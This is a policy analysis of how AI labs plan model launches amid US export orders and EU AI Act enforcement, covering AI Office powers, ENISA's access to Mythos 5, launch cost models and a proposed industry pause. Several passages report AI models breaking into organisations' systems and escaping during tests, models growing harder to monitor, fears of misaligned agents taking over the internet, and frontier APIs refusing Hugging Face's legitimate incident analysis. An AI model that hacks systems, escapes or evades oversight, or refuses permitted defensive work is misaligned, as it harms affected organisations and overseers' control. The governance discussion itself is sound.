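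The EU already had a longer-term plan. On June 3, nine days before the order, the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. Its two main legislative proposals are Chips Act 2.0, which covers semiconductors, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reported that the package sought about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from.

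More data centres would let European companies run more models in Europe, but they would still need a good model. Mistral, the EU's strongest general AI lab, trails the American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubted that Europe should race at all. She told Nolan that smaller, more efficient models might be enough if the performance gap was only a few percentage points. That may be true for summarising documents, but a small gap matters more to a bank defending itself against attackers who use the best models.

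Critics also thought the package was too weak. Under the proposed rules, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded a group promoting European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

Meyers told Raconteur that the proposed act directly affects only what public bodies buy. Foreign cloud companies could still supply them in almost all cases if they proved that they had designed their services to protect European interests. An American lab selling to a German ministry might need a local partner or a different way of hosting its model, while a private company such as Siemens could still buy any model it wanted.

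## European enforcement since August 2026

Any lab that supplies models to European companies must comply with the EU AI Act. The AI Office's enforcement powers under the Act began on August 2, 2026. By early December, it had sent labs many questions but had not publicly used any of its stronger powers.

### Duties before and after launch

Some of the Act's duties apply before a launch and others after it, and several apply only to models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

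| Duty | Models covered | By launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All, except some open-source models | Write it | Keep it up to date |
| Copyright policy | All | Adopt it | Follow it |
| Summary of training content | All | Publish it | Update it if further training changes the content |
| Notice to the Commission | Systemic risk | Send it within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing the model will cross it | Nothing further |
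| Testing and risk reduction | Systemic risk | Assess the risks and reduce them | Repeat as the model and its uses change |
| Security | Systemic risk | Protect the model from theft | Keep protecting it |
| Incident reports | Systemic risk | Prepare a way to track incidents | Report serious incidents |

A lab often has to give notice before it has a model to sell, because it usually crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations during training. The Act requires no licence, so it should delay a launch only if the lab has not finished its preparations or if the lab's own tests reveal a risk that it must reduce.

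Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not face enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay does not cover Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released after the 2025 cutoff.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so a lab may not know how much testing or documentation is enough. Thirteen independent experts wrote a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few labs whose models pose systemic risk.

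Labs that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

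Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Meta still has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own way of meeting them is good enough.

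### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents and information from a lab. The Commission can fine a lab that ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the lab's model is safe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information about a lab's models, the AI Office can't judge whether the lab is meeting its duties.

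Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may also choose to begin with a "structured dialogue" about the lab's own tests and safeguards.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights, the computers that host it, or any level of access that the lab's own employees have. The Commission can also make the lab switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An ordinary API account is enough to check whether a model refuses forbidden requests, but finding out what the model could do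 without its safeguards requires more access.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a lab to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This emergency power is the closest European equivalent to the order Lutnick sent Anthropic in June, but the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence that the lab has broken the Act.

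Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a startup with €30 million could in theory lose half a year's sales. Besides breaches of the Act itself, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failures to answer a request, give access to a model or carry out a required measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

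The AI Office has few people to enforce the rules. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had told Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two counts may differ in date or in whom they include. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, some of them from a scientific panel of 60, but it would struggle to examine several frontier models in depth at once.

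### Questions to the labs

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler had found the supervisors very cooperative before August. He took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected labs to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

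A request did not mean that the Commission suspected a company of wrongdoing. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were about particular incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both labs told the Commission before the public, EU officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent the formal requests because it found the documents the labs had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

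In November the outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both labs for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the labs had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

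On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument for exemption is probably weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, if it was already on sale when it escaped. The argument is stronger for the other OpenAI model, which was unreleased.

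The AI Act may apply to an unreleased model if a lab uses it internally. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a provider uses only for internal processes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A lab that uses a systemic-risk model to write its own software may therefore have to comply before it sells the model. It is less clear whether safety testing counts as internal use.

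The labs may also have a defence based on timing. They disclosed the July incidents before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the underlying duties already applied. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but a court might still have to decide whether the Commission can punish earlier conduct.

### No known delays since August

There is no clear public case since August of a lab delaying or withholding a general-purpose model because of the AI Act, and the Commission has not announced any restrictions on one. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began, with no separate release date for Europe. Privacy law caused most of the earlier European delays, and Apple blamed competition law for the absence of Siri AI.

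This evidence is weaker than a systematic count of releases would be. GovAI's data ended in May, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for the months since. A launch that a lab postponed everywhere would also be easy to miss.

### Muse Wonder and open weights

Meta released its Muse Wonder model on October 12 through its API, its coding tool and the paid tier of its Muse agent. It did not say whether it would publish the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, that choice affects what Meta must document under the Act, because Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation requirements.

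To qualify, Meta would have to publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a free and open-source licence. A licence like Llama 4's, which gave Europeans no rights, would presumably not qualify. Even if it qualified, Meta would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

The choice probably matters less for Muse Wonder than Constantin suggests, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude in coding and professional work. Training a model that strong probably took more than 10^25 operations, in which case Meta would have to provide the full documentation even if it gave the weights away. The exemption is more useful for small models, such as a 30-billion-parameter one that Meta has already published.

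Publishing the weights would also make some duties harder to meet. Meta could not fix or recall the published copies, so it would need to find any serious risks before publication.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

The Commission helped negotiate access to Anthropic's Mythos models for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act. Most of the negotiation took place while the Commission still had no power to demand access for anyone.

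In May OpenAI volunteered to give the EU access to its new model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier could report only "good exchanges" with Anthropic, according to KFGO. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, saying the invitation had come at short notice.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its AI security model after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on May 29. A June report that ENISA already had access seems to have been premature. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, and the EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

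The June export order then interrupted the talks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the model remained limited to approved US organisations for a time even after Commerce lifted the order. On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after the first partners received it. By contrast, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch.

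ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which safeguards were active in the version ENISA received. Test results mean little without that information, because a refusal could come from the model or from a classifier in front of it.

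Anthropic, the US government and the EU's own preparations all contributed to the wait. But while access was voluntary, Anthropic could decide which version to share and for what purpose, and European officials could do little except press it. A regulator that relies on voluntary access may also hesitate to criticise a lab whose next model it wants to see.

The Commission's new powers may have helped ENISA get access. Regnier had warned in the spring that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether they were the reason.

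Even with compulsory access, the AI Office would rely on labs for much of what it knows. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on labs' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reported. The Commission and ENISA are developing a secure testing platform that they plan to finish by the end of 2026. With it, they would not have to arrange a safe place to run each new model.

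### When the US forbids what the EU demands

The Commission could one day demand access to a model that a US order forbids foreigners to use. This conflict could not arise in June, because the US order then in force ended on June 30 and the Commission could not compel access until August 2. Anthropic could keep ENISA waiting without breaking any European rule.

No such case has become public since, so the rest of this account is inference from the two sets of rules. Suppose the Commerce Department reimposed the June order while the AI Office was evaluating the same model. Most of the office's evaluators are presumably not American, so the lab would need a US licence to give them even an API account. Without one, the lab would risk US penalties for giving access, even under a European order, and a European fine for refusing.

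A complete ban on foreign use of a model might cause less conflict than a partial one, because the model would no longer be on sale in Europe and the AI Office would have less reason to hurry. The conflict would be sharper if the United States let Europeans buy a model with safeguards but kept the version without them for Americans. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so an evaluator who wanted to know how dangerous Fable 5 would be if its classifiers failed would need something close to Mythos 5. The AI Office would then have a strong reason to demand the access that the United States had forbidden, in order to evaluate a model that millions of Europeans might be using.

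The lab could apply for a US licence and ask the Commission for more time, which the implementing regulation allows if the lab gives good reasons. It could also offer its own test results, if US rules let it share them. The Commission could appoint American experts to test the model inside the United States. The regulation requires outside experts to be independent and to protect confidential information, but its rules on choosing them do not mention nationality. Their report would still have to leave out any technical details that US law controls.

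If the lab found no way to satisfy both governments, it would probably obey the United States. An American lab has its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing power there, and in June Lutnick threatened both criminal and civil penalties. In Europe, the lab would face a fine and perhaps lose access to the European market.

The Commission could accept less access or use its power to restrict the model. A fine would be harder to justify, since the lab would have refused only because another government forbade it to comply. But the refusal would still be intentional, and neither Article 101 nor the regulation clearly exempts refusals made under foreign orders. Restricting the model would avoid having to decide whether the lab was to blame, but European customers would lose the model because of a dispute between two governments.

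The logs could cause a conflict even if Washington agreed to the evaluation. US officials might make a licence conditional on a record of who used the model and what they asked, while the Commission can forbid the lab from keeping one, to keep its tests confidential. As a compromise, the Commission could keep the record itself and show US officials only what the licence required.

The simplest solution is for Commerce to exempt allied regulators from any future order. It made a similar exception on June 26, when it let approved American organisations give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5. An exemption for the AI Office would be easy to draft, but the US government would have to trust a foreign regulator with a model that it did not trust foreign companies to use.

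## Planning a launch under conflicting rules

Only the US government can exempt allied regulators from its export orders. Until it does, labs have to manage conflicting demands through how they launch their models. They have seven main strategies, which they can combine, but each makes some party's demand harder to meet.

| Strategy | Demand it helps meet | Demand it makes harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
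| One global version built to the strictest rule | Regulators' rules on testing, documents and safeguards | Customers' wish for every feature and few refusals |
| Launching region by region | One regulator's demand for answers before launch | Customers' wish for the same model in all their offices |
| Two forms of one model | Wide public access, with limits on dangerous skills | Foreign regulators' and defenders' demand for the stronger form |
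| Early testing with several governments | Agencies' and regulators' demand for early access | Customers' wish for an early launch |
| Local hosting | Customers' demand for continuity and control of their data | Security agencies' demand that someone can monitor and withdraw the model |
| A fallback model | Customers' demand for continuity | Customers' need for consistent results |
| Shared standards or a statute | Labs' and customers' wish for predictable rules | Officials' wish to act quickly and at their own discretion |

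### One version for every country

A lab can avoid tracking dozens of different rules by meeting the strictest one everywhere. In a 2012 paper and a 2020 book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how companies around the world come to follow EU rules this way, which she called the **Brussels effect**. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal.

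A company facing a strict new EU rule has to decide whether Europe is still worth serving. If it is, the company can sell its compliant version everywhere or keep a looser version for the rest of the world. Let D be the cost of keeping two versions, and S the profit the company would lose outside Europe by selling only the strict one. A single version is the better choice when

D > S

Suppose a second version would cost $50 million a year, and selling only the strict version that follows the EU rule would lose $20 million of profit abroad. The company then saves $30 million by following the EU rule everywhere, although no other country requires it. Selling only the strict version might also increase profit abroad, because customers there may take EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy.

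Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be strongest where multinational firms serve a large EU market, the EU's rules are well designed and stricter than those elsewhere, customers keep buying despite the cost of compliance, and separate versions are expensive. For a language model, the cost of a separate version depends on how early in development it has to split from the original. A lab can switch off a voice feature in one region fairly cheaply, but if a regulator objects to the training data, the lab may need a second training run.

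The record roughly fits this theory. When companies could leave a feature or an app out of Europe, they often did. The AI Act's testing and documentation duties apply to the whole model, and no lab is known to have made a separate European version because of them. It is harder to show that the Act changed what people outside Europe get, since labs would probably have tested their strongest models for cyber risks anyway.

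Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. Congress passed no such laws, but a letter from the Commerce Department in June had a similar effect. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from Americans that evening, so D was in effect infinite and the company applied the restriction to everyone.

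Shutting down the service complied with the order but failed every customer who wanted it to continue. Comparing D and S is useful only if a single version can satisfy everyone. When demands contradict each other, no such version exists, and a lab can't create one by being more cautious. For example, the European Commission might demand a model that the US government had forbidden foreigners to use. The lab could stop serving Europe, but it would lose all its sales there and might still be held responsible for models it had already sold.

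### Separating users by region or by ability

Launching region by region lets a lab answer one regulator's questions while it sells the model elsewhere. Věra Jourová was willing to accept a delay of some months, which supports this approach, and Meta's assistant reached the EU once Meta had answered the Irish regulator. But a company with offices in Paris and New York can't build one product on a model that only half its staff can use. By 2026, labs had also largely stopped delaying European releases, which suggests they usually found compliance cheaper than staying away.

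Regional launches are little help with a rule about nationality, and none with published weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued for letting some users do more with a model than others. Anthropic did this by releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. This meets two demands that a single version can't: ordinary customers want the model now, and security agencies want its most dangerous capabilities kept from most people.

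The design did not prevent the June order, but it let Mythos 5 return early for approved users. OpenAI later used a similar division for GPT-6 Astra without provoking an order. Foreign regulators and defenders then ask for the stronger form, as ENISA did, and the lab has to decide which of them to trust.

### Testing with several governments

Labs have promised early testing to more than one government. Anthropic made detailed commitments to the US government in June, and OpenAI said in August that it would work with governments and safety institutes on models like Astra. Early testing gives security agencies time to prepare and regulators evidence that doesn't come only from the lab.

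Government testing of a model hasn't protected labs from later restrictions by the same government. US agencies had examined Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted it. A written statement of what the testers found and whether any office objected would help a lab more, but another department could still act on its own.

If the United States, Britain and the EU each wanted 30 days to test a model, a lab would wait 30 days if they tested it at the same time and 90 if they took turns. Before setting a launch date, a lab would therefore need to know whether the White House framework allows other governments to test at the same time. But simultaneous testing also puts an unreleased model in three places, which makes a leak or an escape more likely.

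### Local copies and fallback models

European customers such as Orange favour models they can run on their own computers, and the US government wants similar protection. Commey describes a June 2026 national security memorandum that tells agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the systems their missions depend on. That month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable a system that foreign companies were using.

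Hugging Face's response to the July break-in shows why defenders might want a model they can run locally. The company wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

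A fallback model helps only if it isn't affected by whatever made the first model unavailable. Opus 4.8 met this requirement in June, but a model on another lab's API might not have been enough. Neither Opus 4.8 nor an American competitor's model would have helped against an order covering the whole industry.

When customers hold their own copies of a model, nobody can watch for misuse or withdraw the model, which is a loss for security agencies. Commey suggests an emergency mode as a compromise. The lab would relax its safeguards for an identified incident responder, on one case, in an isolated workspace with records that nobody can secretly alter. This would have helped Hugging Face, but it only works if the lab is allowed to serve the customer, so it would not have helped a foreign customer during the June order.

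### Example: launch at once or wait two weeks

In this invented example, a lab expects a new model to earn $10 million a day. If the lab launches at once, there is a 15 percent chance that a government will suspend the model worldwide for 18 days. A suspension would cost $280 million, made up of $180 million in lost revenue and $100 million in refunds, legal fees and lost contracts. If the lab first waits 14 days for a government review, the chance of a suspension falls to 3 percent. The lab could instead run a 14-day preview for approved customers, which would keep 10 percent of the revenue and also lower the chance to 3 percent.

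| Plan | Revenue lost before full launch | Chance of suspension | Expected cost of suspension | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | $0 | 15% | $42m | $42m |
| Wait 14 days | $140m | 3% | $8.4m | $148.4m |
| 14-day preview | $126m | 3% | $8.4m | $134.4m |

Launching at once costs the lab much less than waiting. If the losses from a suspension stay the same, waiting becomes the better choice only when the risk of suspension after an immediate launch exceeds about 53 percent ($148.4 million divided by $280 million). If the risks stay at 15 and 3 percent, the other losses from a suspension would have to reach about $987 million, instead of $100 million, before waiting became the better choice.

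OpenAI still accepted a preview of about two weeks for GPT-5.6. It may have thought the risk was far higher than 15 percent, since the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. In this example, the preview is cheaper than an immediate launch once the risk exceeds 48 percent. OpenAI also had its own safety reasons to go slowly and valued a good relationship with the administration.

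The result depends heavily on the figure of $10 million a day. That figure should include only the money that the new model adds, because many customers will keep paying for the old one while they wait. If the new model adds only $2 million a day, a suspension costs $136 million, launching at once has an expected cost of $20.4 million, and waiting costs $32.1 million. Waiting is then better if the risk exceeds about 24 percent. A lab with a good older model can therefore be more cautious than a startup with only one product. At $10 million a day, three 30-day reviews in sequence would cost $600 million more than three in parallel.

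The lab could also prepare to identify the customers it could lawfully keep serving during a suspension and separate them from the rest. If those customers bring in 40 percent of its revenue, this would save $72 million in a suspension. With a 15 percent risk of suspension, being able to separate them is worth $10.8 million per launch, which would pay for a good deal of work on customer records and access controls. If a review cut the risk to 3 percent, it would be worth only about $2.2 million.

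This sum counts only the lab's own money, and by that measure waiting costs $106.4 million more than launching at once. Suppose the review would also prevent $300 million of expected harm to other people. A lab that counted all of that harm would wait. A lab that counted only a third of it, or $100 million, would launch. The share of harm that a lab counts is χ in Commey's formula for a lab's private incentive, and in this case it changes the decision.

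The sum also leaves out lasting distrust. Some customers might never again build an important product on a model that had once become unavailable, and officials whose request the lab had refused might be quicker to restrict its next model. Competitors could change the result in either direction. One that launched during the 14 days could take customers for good, but customers would have less reason to leave if it faced the same review.

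### Whom withholding delays

Rivals' releases also determine how long withholding a model protects anyone. This matters most for open weights, because a lab can't take them back. Commey compares four policies for a model useful for both attack and defence. The lab can keep it hosted, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing the weights, publish them at once with default safeguards, or publish them at once with almost none.

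For each policy, Commey calculates the total benefit to society:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit at time t, H is the harm, ρ discounts later benefits and harms, and I is the one-time irreversible loss. The model assumes that the lab keeps to its announced plan, that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, each at a constant rate, and that access is all or nothing. It also assumes that skilled adversaries can remove the safeguards from published weights, but that those safeguards still deter many casual attackers.

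Under these assumptions, withholding delays casual attackers the most, and it may delay defenders more than skilled adversaries.

With Commey's baseline figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish the model. This narrowly beats publishing immediately with safeguards, and keeping the model hosted does noticeably worse. All the figures are assumptions, and Commey warns against treating the length of the head start as a recommendation. Across the 2,048 combinations of values Commey tried, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, a head start in 31.3 percent, hosting in 18.3 percent and publishing almost without restrictions in 6.8 percent.

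These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they can't be read as the probability that each policy is right. Hosting was best in 32.3 percent of cases with a wider range and in only 7.7 percent with a narrower one. It is more useful to compare cases by their level of casual misuse. Hosting was best in 2.5 percent of the cases with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most. A lab deciding whether to publish should therefore try hard to estimate how many casual attackers its model would help.

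Commey also calculates how likely a head start is to give the chosen defenders enough time to install their protections. Let μ be the rate per year at which they finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5 and λ at 0.95. At those rates, a head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time if it lasts a year, about 18 percent if it lasts 30 days, and about 9 percent if it lasts 14 days. If the rates are anywhere near right, a two-week preview does little for defenders, though it can still give officials time to test the model. Commey would tie a public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. This seems sensible for open weights, but a company selling a hosted model would dislike a launch date that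 depended on how fast other people patched their software.

A rival's release shortens the benefit of withholding because it gives adversaries another route to a substitute. In the model, the rates of separate routes add up. At a rate of 0.95 per year, skilled adversaries need about 12.6 months on average to find a substitute. If foreign open-weight models add another route with a rate of 1 per year, the average falls to about six months. When defenders can use the same route, their average falls from about 17 months to seven. Withholding then delays both groups less, and the gap between them narrows.

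Commey's model treats the two groups' discoveries as independent, so it leaves out shared events, such as a rival's release that reaches both groups on the same day. It does cover an adversary who already has a substitute. In that case, withholding the AI model has no effect on the adversary and makes sense only if preventing casual misuse and irreversible losses outweighs what defenders lose.

Open-weight substitutes for closed models have been arriving faster. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. But not everyone can use a published model immediately. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a foreign intelligence agency can obtain much more easily than a small hospital can.

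Labs have reasons besides safety to host a model rather than publish it. Hosting protects subscription revenue and gives the lab data about how people use the model, even if it delays no attackers. Labs can also publish for selfish reasons, since publication may win over developers or undercut a competitor's product while any harm from misuse falls on others. A lab's claim that either policy is safer therefore needs evidence about whom that policy delays and for how long.

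### Slowing down together

A lab that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has a reason to keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down. In June, Anthropic proposed that the leading labs find a way to pause together, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

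In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Training would continue, but labs would take enough time to make each model safe and let the evaluators confirm it.

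Amodei's first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process that could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study these problems in them.

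The plan would help with demands that differ only in strictness. If several governments trusted the same evaluators, a lab might not have to repeat its tests for each one. A shared delay would also reduce the revenue a cautious lab loses to its rivals. But an agreement between labs doesn't bind governments, so it couldn't have stopped the June order or let a lab give the AI Office a model that Washington had forbidden foreigners to use.

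American competition law is the most immediate obstacle to a coordinated pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, without weighing their benefits, and judge most others by whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Lawfare called such a pause a hard case because it limits what competitors produce, as a cartel does, but its purpose is safety. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a pause.

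Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss certain safety matters. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and cites the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It includes no internal documents and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Even a weak lawsuit could lead labs' lawyers to advise them to stop talking to each other.

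A lawyer at the firm V&E argued that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the antitrust debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This is probably truer of sharing test methods than of agreeing when to launch. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, so an agreement to delay a launch worldwide might be illegal in Europe even if the US granted an antitrust waiver.

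Some critics thought the request for a waiver was a way to protect the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of labs that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging" in October, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Amodei had given the critics some grounds by writing that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was also ahead when it proposed the slowdown, and limiting the pace of development makes it harder for others to catch up.

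This is a good reason not to let the labs set the limit among themselves, though it doesn't make the danger less real, and a sincere leading lab would also have reason to propose the same plan. A broad exemption would let labs delay a product to protect profits and claim the delay was for safety. A waiver for sharing information about dangerous behaviour, with officials present, would be much harder to abuse.

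In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected to self-regulation. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and can punish them. He also expected modestly paid evaluators who work beside very well-paid engineers to end up applying for jobs at the lab. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but it does so voluntarily and could stop.

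The White House preferred a voluntary approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. Under its terms, as Basu (2026) summarized them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Such an accord might spread good practices, but it doesn't give a lab a reason to wait while its rivals launch.

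A statute could bind every lab without requiring competitors to negotiate the limits privately. By July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found them remarkably similar, but they differed on important details. The Institute for Security and Technology compared Anthropic's June proposal to aircraft testing because it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

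Anthropic's proposal would also require labs to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, The Decoder reported. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep labs from picking the most lenient one. This partly answers Karpf's objection, because a lab could no longer send the evaluators away.

Much of this resembles what the EU already requires. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei's September essay did not mention Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that companies that follow EU rules everywhere would lobby other governments to adopt them, so that their competitors faced the same costs. Amodei gave different reasons, but a similar American law would also impose those costs on competitors, and labs could use more of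 the same documents and tests in the US and the EU.

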